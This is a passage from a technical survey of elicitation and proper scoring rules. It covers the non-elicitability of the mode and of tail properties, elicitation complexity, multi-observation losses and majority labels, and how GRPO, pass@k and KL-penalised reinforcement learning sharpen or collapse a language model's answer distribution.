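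- An even mixture loses 10 with probability 0.025, 6 with probability 0.05 and 4 or less the rest of the time. Its worst 10% consists of all the 10s, all the 6s and a few of the 4s, and averages 6.5.

Expected shortfall is not elicitable. Gneiting suggests that this may partly explain why so few studies had compared forecasts of it, whereas many had compared forecasts of quantiles, which are elicitable. Steinwart and colleagues show that expectiles are the only elicitable risk measures that are also "coherent", meaning that they satisfy standard requirements for measuring financial risk. Quantiles generally don't meet these requirements, although expected shortfall does.

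### When convex level sets are enough

Convex level sets are necessary for a loss to elicit a property, and sometimes they are also sufficient. Steinwart and colleagues proved that they are sufficient for properties defined on all bounded densities, under two conditions. The property must be continuous, so that a small change in the distribution changes its value only slightly. It must also be possible to raise or lower the property's value by making a small change to any distribution.

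The proof constructs the loss. If the level sets are convex, then for each possible report t, a flat boundary can separate the distributions whose true value is below t from those whose true value is above it. This boundary gives a function V(t, y) whose average is positive when t is too high, negative when it is too low and zero when it is correct. Integrating V over t from a fixed starting point to r gives a loss whose average is lowest when r is the true value. For the mean, V(t, y) = t − y, and the loss is half the squared error, apart from a term that doesn't depend on r.

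The mode is not a continuous function of the distribution. If a density has two peaks of almost equal height, a tiny change in the density can move the mode from one peak to the other.

### The mode of a continuous variable

The mode of a continuous variable is the value where its density is highest. It passes the level-set test, because if two densities are both highest at r, every mixture of them is highest there too. But the ordinary 0/1 loss doesn't elicit it, because any exact value has probability zero, so every report has an expected loss of 1.

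One remedy is to set the loss to 0 whenever the report is within a distance c of the outcome. This elicits the midpoint of the modal interval, which is the interval of length 2c that contains the most probability. Gneiting mentions a version from survival analysis. Its proponents argued that most people would call a prediction of two months reasonably accurate if the patient died after one to four months.

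For continuous densities, the midpoint approaches the mode as c shrinks to zero. But each value of c gives a different loss, and Gneiting wrote that he did not know whether any single loss elicits the mode.

Heinrich (2014) proved in *The mode functional is not elicitable* that no loss elicits the mode when the variable can have any density. Later papers describe the scope of this result differently. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, say it covers "unimodal" distributions with densities. Heinrich uses that word for densities with a single highest point, even if they have lower peaks elsewhere or are discontinuous. Many statisticians reserve it for densities with only one peak, which his proof does not cover. The proof uses densities with a tall, thin spike at the mode that contains almost none of the probability, while nearly all the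 rest lies elsewhere.

Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, question how much such spikes matter in applied work, where it is usually reasonable to assume a continuous density or a single peak. They prove that the mode is not elicitable even when every density is continuous and has only one local maximum. The question matters in practice because the Bank of England, for example, publishes the mode of its inflation forecast alongside the mean and median.

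Their proof starts with two possible reports, x₁ and x₂, and any interval that contains both. A density on the interval can be arbitrarily close to uniform and still have a slight peak at x₁. If a loss elicits the mode, x₁ must then have a lower expected loss than x₂. Another density, just as close to uniform, can peak at x₂, which reverses the order. As both densities approach uniform, the difference in expected loss must shrink to zero, so the two reports must have the same average loss over the interval.

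This is true of every interval containing both points. Comparing one interval with a slightly longer one shows that the two reports also have the same average loss over the added strip. L(x₁, y) and L(x₂, y) must therefore be equal for almost every y outside the gap between x₁ and x₂, and a similar argument covers the gap. So the loss is essentially the same whatever the forecaster reports, and it can't elicit the mode or any other property that varies between distributions.

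If the densities are also symmetric, the mean, median and mode are the same number, so squared error elicits all three, provided the variance is finite.

Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, found that the mode cannot be computed from any finite number of other reported properties if those properties are "identifiable", as means and quantiles are. Their result covers smooth, bounded densities with a single highest point, and mixtures of normal distributions. It does not cover the densities with only one local maximum that Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler later studied.

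| Distributions allowed | Result for the mode | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete, with one most probable outcome | elicitable with the 0/1 loss | Heinrich |
| Any density with a single highest point, continuous or not | not elicitable | Heinrich |
| Smooth, bounded densities with a single highest point | not computable from finitely many identifiable, elicitable reports | Dearborn and Frongillo |
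| Continuous densities with only one local maximum | not elicitable | Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler |
| Continuous, symmetric densities with one peak and finite variance | elicitable with squared error | Gneiting |

Statisticians can still estimate a mode from data, often by finding the interval that contains the most values and narrowing it as the sample grows, but a narrow interval can be unreliable. Dearborn and Frongillo repeated a simulation of Heinrich's in which the density has a narrow peak near −2 and a broad peak at 2. The narrow peak is the mode, but it is only about 3% higher than the broad one. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 10,000 values and looked for the interval containing the most. When the interval was 0.2 wide, the estimate was closer to the true mode than to the other peak in only 447 trials. For three narrower intervals, this happened in between 424 and 433 trials.

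With an interval extending 0.5 on each side, the estimate was never closer to the mode than to the other peak. The interval's width caused this, not sampling error. An interval that wide contains a probability of about 0.196 around the broad peak and 0.177 around the narrow one, so the interval with the most probability is at the wrong peak. Two peaks of nearly equal height are a hard case, and the stronger guarantees for estimating modes usually assume only one peak.

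### Worst cases and other tail properties

Properties of extreme outcomes can also pass the level-set test without being elicitable. Suppose one insurance policy can cost at most 1 million dollars and another can cost up to 100 million. Any mixture of the two has a worst case of 100 million, however small the second policy's share. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, study all properties whose value for a mixture is the larger of the two original values. If both distributions have the same value, the mixture has it too, so the level sets are convex.

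Their proof that none of these properties is elicitable, unless it is constant, is by contradiction. If some loss elicited the worst case, a report of 1 would have a lower expected loss than a report of 100 under the first policy and a higher one under the second. In a mixture of the two policies, the difference between these expected losses changes linearly with the second policy's share, so the two reports must tie at some share between 0 and 1. But the worst case of that mixture is 100, so a report of 100 should have a strictly lower expected loss than a report of 1.

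This rules out eliciting the worst case and the standard measures of how quickly probability falls as outcomes get larger. Under mild conditions, they can't be elicited even alongside a finite number of other properties.

Asking for the whole distribution doesn't solve the problem either. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that proper scoring rules can barely distinguish some very different tails, and their proof also relies on mixing distributions. Suppose a forecaster mixes a share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution into an otherwise correct forecast. Her expected loss rises by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a constant that depends on the two distributions. This increase approaches zero as λ does, but for every λ above zero the forecast has the wrong kind of tail.

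A less extreme property is often a better target. The 0.99-quantile is elicitable, although it may take a lot of data to estimate well.

### A model that must give one answer

For a finite list of answers, the mode is easy to elicit, since the usual reward for a correct answer is 1 minus the 0/1 loss, and reporting the most probable answer minimizes the expected loss. If two answers tie for most probable, reporting either is optimal.

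Gneiting shows that any loss that elicits a property also gives a proper scoring rule for whole distributions, which computes the property from the reported distribution and applies the loss to it. The rule is generally not strictly proper, because many distributions share the same value of the property. A loss on single answers can therefore elicit the mode but reveal almost nothing else about the distribution. For example, "rain" was the best answer whether its probability was 0.51 or 0.99.

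When a numerical question asks for a rounded answer, rounding turns a continuous quantity into a discrete one. A developer who gives credit only for an exact match then elicits the most probable rounded value, which can depend on how precise the rounding is. For example, if a model's beliefs match the density with peaks near −2 and 2, its best answer is 2 when the question asks for a whole number but −2.0 when it asks for one decimal place.

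## Eliciting a property through several reports or several observations

When no loss elicits a property, a forecaster can often report other, elicitable quantities from which the property can be computed. Statisticians call this indirect elicitation. Another option is to score a single report against several outcomes at once.

### Computing the variance from two reports

The parcel from the earlier example takes 1, 2, 3 or 24 days with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. To elicit the variance, ask for the mean m and the mean square s under the loss

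(m − y)² + (s − y²)².

Each term is a squared error, so the best reports are m = E[Y] = 4 and s = E[Y²] = 61. The variance is s − m² = 61 − 16 = 45.

Frongillo and Kash prove that the variance needs two reports, whereas the squared mean needs only one, the mean. Suppose a single elicitable report t determined the variance, and two distributions had the same t but different means. An even mixture of them would also have the same t, because elicitable properties have convex level sets, so it would have the same variance. But mixing increases the variance by a quarter of the squared distance between the means. Distributions with the same t must therefore have the same mean, so t would have to determine both the mean and the variance.

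### What counts as one report

The elicitation complexity of a property is the smallest number of jointly elicitable reports from which someone can compute it. Without further conditions, this definition gives every property a complexity of 1, because one real number can encode any number of others. For example, a forecaster who believes two probabilities are 0.4999 and 0.2000 can interleave their digits and report 0.42909090. The scorer separates the digits and applies the Brier loss to the two probabilities. Frongillo and Kash point out that a single number can even encode a whole distribution on the real line.

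A code like this is of little use for training. If the first probability rises from 0.4999 to 0.5000, the correct report jumps from about 0.43 to 0.52.

Frongillo and Kash therefore count only identifiable reports. A list of k reports r is identifiable if some function V(r, y) with k components averages zero exactly when all the reports are correct. For the mean, V is r − y. For the α-quantile of a continuous variable, V is 1 − α when y ≤ r and −α otherwise. The slopes of a smooth loss usually provide such a function, since they average zero at the best report. The interleaved code has no such function, because one equation can't determine two independent probabilities.

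This condition completes the proof for the variance. For a fixed r, an equation of this kind imposes one linear condition on the distribution, and so does fixing the mean. If a single identifiable report determined the mean, it would therefore have the same level sets as the mean, so it couldn't distinguish between distributions with the same mean and different variances.

### How many reports a property needs

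If there are n possible outcomes, n − 1 probabilities determine the whole distribution, so no property needs more than n − 1 reports. Frongillo and Kash found a much lower limit for many properties that are Bayes risks, where a Bayes risk is the lowest expected loss a forecaster can achieve. For example, the variance is the Bayes risk of squared error, which a forecaster achieves by reporting the mean.

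If a loss L(a, y) elicits k numbers a, then k + 1 reports are enough for its Bayes risk. The extra report, b, is a forecast of the loss itself, and the joint loss is

H(b) + h(b)(L(a, y) − b),

where h is positive and decreasing, and H is a function whose slope is h. To see why this works, write R for the expected value of L(a, Y). With a fixed, the slope of the expected joint loss in b is h′(b)(R − b). This is negative when b is below R and positive when b is above it, so the best b is R. The expected joint loss is then H(R), which increases with R, so the best a is the one that makes R smallest.

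Frongillo and Kash also prove a matching lower bound. The Bayes risk needs at least as many reports as the property that L elicits, and usually one more, unless that property alone determines the risk. Entropy is an exception because it is the Bayes risk of the log loss, which elicits the whole distribution, and the distribution determines the entropy. With one observation per question, eliciting the entropy therefore takes as many reports as eliciting every probability.

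| Property | Reports needed | Reports that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Squared mean | 1 | the mean |
| Variance | 2 | the mean and the mean square |
| Probability of the most likely of n answers | 2 | that answer and its probability |
| Expected shortfall | 2 | a quantile and the shortfall |
| Weighted average of expected shortfalls at k levels | k + 1 | k quantiles and the average |
| Entropy, n outcomes | n − 1 | all but one of the probabilities |
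| Entropy, continuous variable | infinitely many | the whole distribution |

The number of reports a property needs depends on which reports the definition allows. For the probability of the most likely answer, Frongillo and Kash widen their definition slightly to allow a report chosen from a finite list. An earlier definition by Nicolas Lambert and colleagues required each report to be elicitable on its own, so under it the same property needs n − 1 reports.

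### A quantile together with expected shortfall

The variance isn't elicitable on its own, but the mean and variance are jointly elicitable because they carry the same information as the mean and the mean square, which are each elicitable. Frongillo and Kash once conjectured that a property that isn't elicitable on its own could belong to a jointly elicitable set only if that set carried the same information as a set of individually elicitable properties. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, disproved the conjecture by showing that a quantile and expected shortfall are jointly elicitable.

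For the worst 10% of losses, expected shortfall is the lowest average that any choice of z can give to

z + max(y − z, 0)/0.1,

and the best z is the 0.9-quantile. Portfolios A and B from the earlier example both have a shortfall of 6 million dollars. For A, any z from 0 to 2 is best, while for B it is any z from 4 to 6. Their mixture must use one z for both, which is why its shortfall rises to 6.5. If two distributions have the same quantile as well as the same shortfall, mixing them changes neither, because the expression is an ordinary average once z is fixed.

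Expected shortfall is therefore a Bayes risk, and the joint loss elicits the pair when this expression replaces L(a, y). Fissler and Ziegel require only that the distributions have finite means and a unique quantile at the chosen level.

The result is weaker than a loss for expected shortfall alone would be, because it only allows comparisons between joint estimates of the shortfall and the quantile (Brehmer, 2017, *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*). If a bank reports exactly the right shortfall but a poor quantile, its report can have a higher expected loss than one that gets both slightly wrong.

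### Why finitely many reports don't give the continuous mode

Dearborn and Frongillo prove that no finite number of identifiable reports determines the mode of a continuous variable. They do this by changing a distribution's mode without changing any of the reports.

Knowing a density's mean isn't enough to determine its mode. For example, suppose a density has three narrow bumps of the same shape, centred at 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. Its mode is 0 and its mean is 0.95. If the probabilities change to 0.346, 0.358 and 0.296, the mean is still 0.95, but the mode is now 1.

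For k reports, the proof starts with a density that has one tallest bump and more than k slightly shorter ones. The reports impose k linear equations on the heights of the bumps, and since more than k heights are free to change, some combination of changes leaves every equation satisfied. Dearborn and Frongillo scale up these changes until another bump overtakes the tallest. This can happen before any height becomes negative, because every bump starts at more than half the greatest height. Rescaling the density to a total probability of 1 keeps the equations satisfied, so the reports are the same but the mode is different.

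The proof also applies to the midpoint of the modal interval, even though the 0/1 loss with a tolerance elicits it with a single report. That report isn't identifiable, and the theorem doesn't rule out such reports, including codes like the interleaved digits. Frongillo and Kash take the result as a sign that the loss for the modal interval will be hard to optimise in practice.

### Scoring one report against two outcomes

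Suppose y₁ and y₂ are two independent outcomes from the same distribution. Half their squared difference averages to the variance:

½E(Y₁ − Y₂)² = ½(E[Y₁²] + E[Y₂²]) − E[Y₁]E[Y₂] = E[Y²] − E[Y]².

Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, use this to elicit the variance with one report v and the loss

(v − ½(y₁ − y₂)²)².

Half the squared difference between the delivery times of two independent parcels has a mean equal to the variance, here 45 days squared. Squared error elicits a mean, so scoring a report against this quantity elicits the variance. Pairs in which exactly one parcel goes astray make up only 18% of pairs but contribute 44.5 of the 45, so a small sample could give a very poor estimate.

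This is consistent with the level-set argument against eliciting the variance. That argument used a fair coin toss to choose between an outcome certain to be 0 and one certain to be 1. A single draw has the same distribution whether one toss settles every draw or each draw gets its own toss. The distribution of two draws differs, because they always agree in the first case and disagree half the time in the second.

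Scoring against several observations at once can reduce the number of reports needed by much more than one. For example, ecologists can measure the diversity of species in a region using the probability that two draws match, Σ Q(y)². With one observation at a time, eliciting this probability takes n − 1 reports, as many as eliciting the whole distribution. With two observations, it takes one report, scored by its squared distance from 1 if the draws match and from 0 if they differ.

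Adding observations can also reduce the number of reports needed in stages. The ninth central moment, the average of (Y − E[Y])⁹, can be elicited with nine reports and one observation, four reports and three observations, or one report and nine observations. But extra observations don't always help. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues construct a smooth property of three-outcome distributions that one smooth report cannot elicit with any finite number of observations, although two reports are enough with a single observation.

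Repeated observations can also reveal how sure a forecaster is about the distribution itself. Suppose one forecaster knows that a coin is fair, and another knows only that it has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on one toss, but for two heads in a row, the first says 0.25 and the second says 0.5. More generally, *Elicitability* (2025) shows that if n observations elicit the mean of a forecaster's belief about an unknown quantity, 2n observations elicit the variance of that belief.

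However, many questions, such as what the weather will be on a given day, have only one outcome. Frongillo, Mehta and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Observation Regression*, note that these losses seem to require several labels drawn independently for the same input. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues suggest pairing similar inputs instead. They tested this on simulated data whose mean followed a sine wave and whose variance was always 1. One method fitted one straight line to the mean and another to the mean square, then computed the variance from them. The other fitted a straight line directly to half the squared differences between neighbouring points. With enough data, the second method was far more accurate. The test favoured it by design, because a straight line can represent a constant variance but not a sine wave.

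### Individual labels and majority labels

It is easier to collect several human labels for the same item than several observations of the same day's weather. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain comment toxic, and five people label it independently. If the dataset keeps all five labels, the log or Brier loss on individual labels elicits the true share, 0.6. Pairs of labels can also be used to score a direct report of the probability that two people agree, which is 0.52 here.

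Many datasets keep only the majority label. The same loss is still proper, but it now elicits the probability that at least three of the five people say "toxic", which is 0.68. With 25 people this probability is 0.85, and it approaches 1 as the number grows, so paying for more labels per comment moves the model's report further from the distribution of opinion.

A developer who knows that five independent people labelled every comment could convert 0.68 back into 0.6. With 25 people, the conversion is very sensitive to small errors, because shares of 0.8 and 0.9 both produce a "toxic" majority more than 99.9% of the time.

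No conversion helps when the model can't tell apart comments that people judge differently. For example, people might split evenly on every comment in one set, while in another set they agree on every comment and judge half of them toxic. Half the labels are "toxic" in both sets, whether each comment gets its majority label or one randomly chosen label. Two labels per comment are enough to distinguish the sets, because they agree half the time in the first set and always in the second.

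Dataset builders can easily avoid the problem by storing how many people chose each label, as long as it doesn't matter who they were. Three "toxic" labels and two "not toxic" labels make ten pairs, of which four agree. But the labels must be independent. People who see each other's answers will probably agree too often, and the loss would then elicit that inflated rate.

### Choosing weights when the model can't match every report

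Indirect elicitation usually adds up several losses, and a developer must choose their weights. If the model can match every quantity, any choice of positive weights gives the same optimum. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, study models that cannot match every quantity.

A Poisson distribution, for example, has a single parameter θ, which is both its mean and its variance, so its mean square is θ + θ². No value of θ matches both the parcel's mean of 4 and its mean square of 61. Fitting only the mean gives θ = 4, and fitting only the mean square gives θ = 7.33. Weighting the two errors equally gives θ = 7.31, because errors in the mean square are much larger and dominate the total.

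Hu and Kash fitted several one-parameter models to samples of 1,000 values from normal distributions. As they increased the weight on one loss, the estimated variance moved steadily in one direction. The best weight was zero or infinite, which means dropping one of the losses. Their theorem for two quantities gives the conditions under which this happens and those under which a finite weight is best. For the Poisson model, it implies that ignoring the mean gives the most accurate variance estimate. Experiments on skewness, which depends on three quantities, mostly showed the same steady movement, but the theory for three quantities mainly covers linear cases.

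The best weights can still leave a large error. The parcel's true variance is 45, but no choice of weights raises the Poisson estimate above 7.33. Minimizing the loss on pairs of outcomes would set θ to 45, which gives the right variance but predicts an average delivery time of 45 days.

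## Why maximising expected reward elicits the most likely answer

The usual reward for a language model is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If we treat the model's sampling distribution as its report, the expected reward is the linear score from the rain example. The best policy is therefore to give the most likely answer every time, rather than to report the distribution honestly.

### Problems that the model can't tell apart

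Most training problems have only one correct answer, but a model that can't yet tell some problems apart still faces a distribution over correct answers. In *Beyond Sharpening*, Fan (2026) considers a class of such problems. The usual method gives the correct answer, A, for 70% of them. The other 30% contain a subtle condition that changes the answer to B. Until the model learns to detect the condition, it has to use the same sampling distribution q for the whole class.

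Its expected reward has the same form as in the rain example, 0.3 + 0.4q(A), so the optimum is q(A) = 1. More generally, if b(a) is the share of problems with answer a, the expected reward is

Σ_a b(a) q(a).

This is linear in q. It is a weighted average of the shares, so it can't exceed the largest share, and it reaches that value only when all the probability is on the mode. A model that samples A and B honestly, in proportions of 70 to 30, is right 58% of the time, while one that always answers A is right 70% of the time. (If the 70% and 30% are shares of people instead of problems, the same optimum erases the minority's opinion.)

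*SanSi* (2026) says such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability". This hurts the model when it can try more than once. With 16 samples per problem, the honest model gives the correct answer at least once on 99.9% of the problems, but the other model still does so on only 70%. The honest model can also keep learning, because the rewards for its occasional correct B answers help it learn to detect the condition, while a model that never answers B gets no such rewards.

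### Accuracy as a Brier score plus agreement

Fan derives an identity that separates the honest part of this objective from the rest. Write a* for the correct answer, and turn the Brier loss into a score by subtracting it from 1:

B(q, a*) = 1 − Σ_a (q(a) − 1{a = a*})² = 2q(a*) − Σ_a q(a)².

Rearranging gives

q(a*) = ½ B(q, a*) + ½ Σ_a q(a)².

The left side is the probability that one sample is correct. The sum on the right is the probability that two independent samples agree. Single-sample accuracy is therefore half a strictly proper score plus half the probability of agreement.

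| Sampling distribution | Half the Brier score | Half the chance of agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% A, 30% B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 100% A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Always answering A worsens the Brier score, but the gain in agreement outweighs that loss. The agreement term doesn't depend on the label (the known correct answer used for grading). It rises whenever probability concentrates on one answer, right or wrong, so it rewards sharpening.

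The same split applies to each sample. The reward r for an answer a equals (r − q(a)) + q(a), where the label-free term q(a) is larger for answers the model already gives often. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.15 and the most common wrong answer has 0.50. The label-free term is then 0.15 for the correct answer and 0.50 for the wrong one. For the wrong answer, the other term is −0.50, so the total reward is still 0.

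On a single problem, the agreement term does no harm at the optimum, because both terms are highest when the model always gives the correct answer. They conflict only when several problems share a distribution. Fan argues that the conflict also affects problems a model can partly tell apart, because all problems share the model's parameters. If the most common answer is already correct on most problems, the combined updates train the model to sharpen its distribution in general, including on problems where its most common answer is wrong.

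Accuracy can be split into a strictly proper score plus a label-free quantity X(q) in only one way, up to a constant. For the honest report q = b to be optimal, b(a) − ∂X/∂q(a) must be the same for every answer at q = b. The slope of X must therefore be q(a) plus a common number, which makes X half the chance of agreement. Suppose three answers are correct on shares (0.625, 0.125, 0.25) of the problems. Subtracting half of X from accuracy moves the optimal report to (0.875, 0, 0.125), and subtracting twice X moves it to about (0.48, 0.23, 0.29). Fan proposes a training method that removes the agreement term for most of the run.

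### A test for other objectives

Many training objectives are increasing functions f(p) that depend only on p, the probability given to the correct answer. These are local scores, so by the proof about local scores, honesty can be optimal only if t·f′(t) is the same for every answer, where t is the answer's true share.

Fan shows that t·f′(t) is also the label-free part of the reward for an answer with probability t. The objective sharpens the distribution if this term increases with t, because common answers then gain more than rare ones, and flattens it if the term decreases. With three or more answers, the term is constant only for the log score.

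To apply the test to GRPO, we need its f. Davis and Recht (2025) derive it in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* from GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, this standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the gradient of p by √(p(1 − p)) gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO approximately maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so it maximises the average of p.

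Another common objective is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. The last column below gives the optimal report when the true shares are (0.625, 0.125, 0.25).

| Objective | f(p) | t·f′(t) | Effect | Optimal report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Dr. GRPO) | p | t | sharpens | (1, 0, 0) |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | √(t/(1 − t)) | sharpens | (1, 0, 0) |
| pass@4 | 1 − (1 − p)⁴ | 4t(1 − t)³ | sharpens below t = ¼, flattens above | (0.51, 0.16, 0.33) |
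| Log score | log p | 1 | neither | (0.625, 0.125, 0.25) |

The distribution that maximises pass@4 is flatter than the true distribution because a second correct sample adds nothing to the score, so it helps to spread the four attempts over more answers.

GRPO's optimum can spread probability over several answers. If the true shares are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the function above is maximised at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which still gives the most common answer twice its true share. Accuracy is maximised at (1, 0, 0).

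The log score passes the test but is hard to use with sampled answers, because its slope is 1/p, which no finite group of samples can estimate without bias. MaxRL approximates the log score, but with groups of eight its optimum is about (0.73, 0.01, 0.26), which nearly eliminates the rarest answer.

Davis and Recht think the choice of f matters less. If a model is flexible enough to treat every problem separately, every increasing f has the same optimum, which is to answer every problem correctly. They compare choosing between GRPO and simpler methods to choosing between two standard classification losses, neither of which is best for every task. Their view is consistent with Fan's analysis, because the optimal reports in the table differ only for problems that the model can't tell apart.

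### Which errors GRPO removed

Fan measured what GRPO changes in practice by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on competition-style mathematics problems. Training lasted 150 steps, each with 32 problems and 8 samples per problem. He then tested the model on the 500 problems in MATH-500, with 16 samples for each.

He grouped the errors by what would remove them. Some disappear when the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, is lowered from 1.0 to 0.6. Others disappear when the most common of 16 sampled answers replaces a single sample. In the rest, the correct answer either appears among the 16 samples but isn't the most common, or doesn't appear at all.

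| Type of error (% of answers at temperature 1.0) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by lowering the temperature | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| Removed by majority vote | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| Correct answer sampled but outvoted | 15.6 | 16.8 |
| Correct answer never sampled | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| All errors | 61.2 | 48.6 |

The whole improvement came from errors that a user could have removed by taking a majority vote over the original model's answers, without knowing which were correct. Accuracy at a temperature of 0.6 rose from 51.5% to 55.7%, but majority-vote accuracy fell slightly, from 68.0% to 66.8%. On AMC 22–24, a harder set of competition problems, the share solved at least once in 16 samples fell from 56.7% to 53.7%.

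These results are good evidence that GRPO mainly concentrated the model's existing distribution. They are weaker evidence that it suppressed correct minority answers, since the 1.2-point rise in outvoted answers is only about six problems. Fan acknowledges that short training may hide the effect. In his simulation of problems that can't be told apart, 2,000 steps of GRPO raised single-sample accuracy from 49% to 64% but cut pass@16 from 82% to 64.5%. By then, extra samples nearly always repeated the first answer.

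Sharpening can raise average accuracy because the most common answer is usually right. Fan tested five models on another set of 300 problems. Among the problems where a model gave both correct and wrong answers, the correct answer was in the minority on only 4% to 22%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly concludes that this kind of training helps when the dominant answer is correct and does harm when the correct answer is present but not dominant. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) attributes falls in pass@k to the way training redistributes probability across problems, so a fall doesn't show that a model has reached a fixed limit.

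### The penalty for leaving the reference model

The usual defence against collapse is the penalty β KL(π ‖ π_ref) for moving away from the reference model. With this penalty, the optimum has a simple formula. For one prompt, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The divergence of any policy π from π* is

KL(π ‖ π*) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − (1/β) Σ_y π(y) r(y) + log Z.

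Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Since Z doesn't depend on π, the objective is highest when KL(π ‖ π*) is zero, which happens only at π = π*.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpreted this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward, and π* as the posterior. They argued that plain reward maximisation treats a language model as a device for choosing the best output, which leads to collapse, while the penalty makes its whole distribution matter. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) used this interpretation in a wider discussion of AI safety and noted that in practice an explicit penalty often achieves little more than stopping training early.

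The algebra is correct, but the "evidence" isn't evidence about how often each answer is correct. Someone who learned the answers to all the problems in Fan's class would report 70% A and 30% B. Maximising the penalised objective instead multiplies the reference probability of A by exp(0.7/β) and that of B by exp(0.3/β), then normalises. Even if the reference model already reports 70% and 30%, the optimum gives A more than 70% for every positive β.

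It is true that the penalty keeps every answer possible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives a positive probability to everything the reference model can produce, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. But a positive probability can be far too small to matter. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two outputs using the ratio

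π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

If the reference model gives two outputs the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, the value *DeepSeek-R1* used, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A policy that reaches this optimum has effectively collapsed, even though the training algorithm has worked perfectly.

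A larger β preserves more of the alternatives but also keeps more low-reward outputs. It can change which output is most likely at the optimum. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, one output has a reward of 1.0 and another has a reward of 0.75, but the reference model produces the lower-reward output about seven times as often. At the optimum, the lower-reward output is more likely when β is above about 0.13, and the higher-reward output is more likely when β is below that.

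### Why the direction of the penalty isn't decisive

The penalty above is a reverse KL divergence, with the trained policy first, while the forward version is KL(π_ref ‖ π). A common rule of thumb is that reverse KL is mode-seeking and forward KL is mass-covering, so switching to forward KL might seem to prevent collapse.

The rule comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. If a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two separate peaks, minimising reverse KL usually puts the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both. But a model flexible enough to match the whole distribution brings both divergences to zero by doing so. GX-Chen and colleagues show this in simulations.

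The rule also concerns the divergence from a fixed target, whereas the penalty measures the divergence from the reference model. Combined with the reward, it determines what the target is. With a forward penalty, the optimum is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The two penalties thus have different optima, and both can be concentrated. The table applies them to Fan's class, starting from a reference model that honestly answers B 30% of the time.

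| β | Optimal share of B, reverse penalty | Optimal share of B, forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 0.01 | about 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 0.07% |

The forward penalty leaves more probability on the minority answer, and by a huge factor when β is small. But at β = 0.001, 16 samples would still include a B only about 1% of the time. Changing the direction of the penalty can therefore help without making the optimum honest, which may help reconcile GX-Chen and colleagues' argument with that of Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who criticise the field's focus on reverse KL in *The Choice of Divergence*.

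### Several correct answers with the same reward

Some prompts have more than one correct answer, such as a programming task with several valid solutions. If every correct answer has a reward of 1 and every other answer has a reward of 0, the expected reward is the total probability of correct answers. This total doesn't depend on how the model divides the probability among them, so infinitely many distributions are optimal, including diverse ones and ones concentrated on a single answer.

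The reference penalty selects one of them. When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor in GX-Chen and colleagues' ratio is 1, so the ratio of the answers' probabilities is the same at the optimum as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every good answer to be likely, but it is the desired result for someone who wants to preserve the reference model's distribution over correct answers.

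Training often makes a model more one-sided than this optimum requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs, over several values of β, ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. The optimum can't explain this unless the original model was almost as one-sided.

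Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the training updates. A model computes probabilities from numbers called logits, and plain gradient ascent raises an answer's logit at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. If two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, their advantages are equal, but the first answer's logit rises one and a half times as fast. Its probability stays higher, so its next updates are larger too. Sinha and colleagues attribute the collapse to the objective, but expected reward is the same however the model divides probability between equally good answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) finds the same collapse onto one answer in an idealised model and attributes it to the dynamics of training, which seems the better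 description.

### Models that can't represent the optimum

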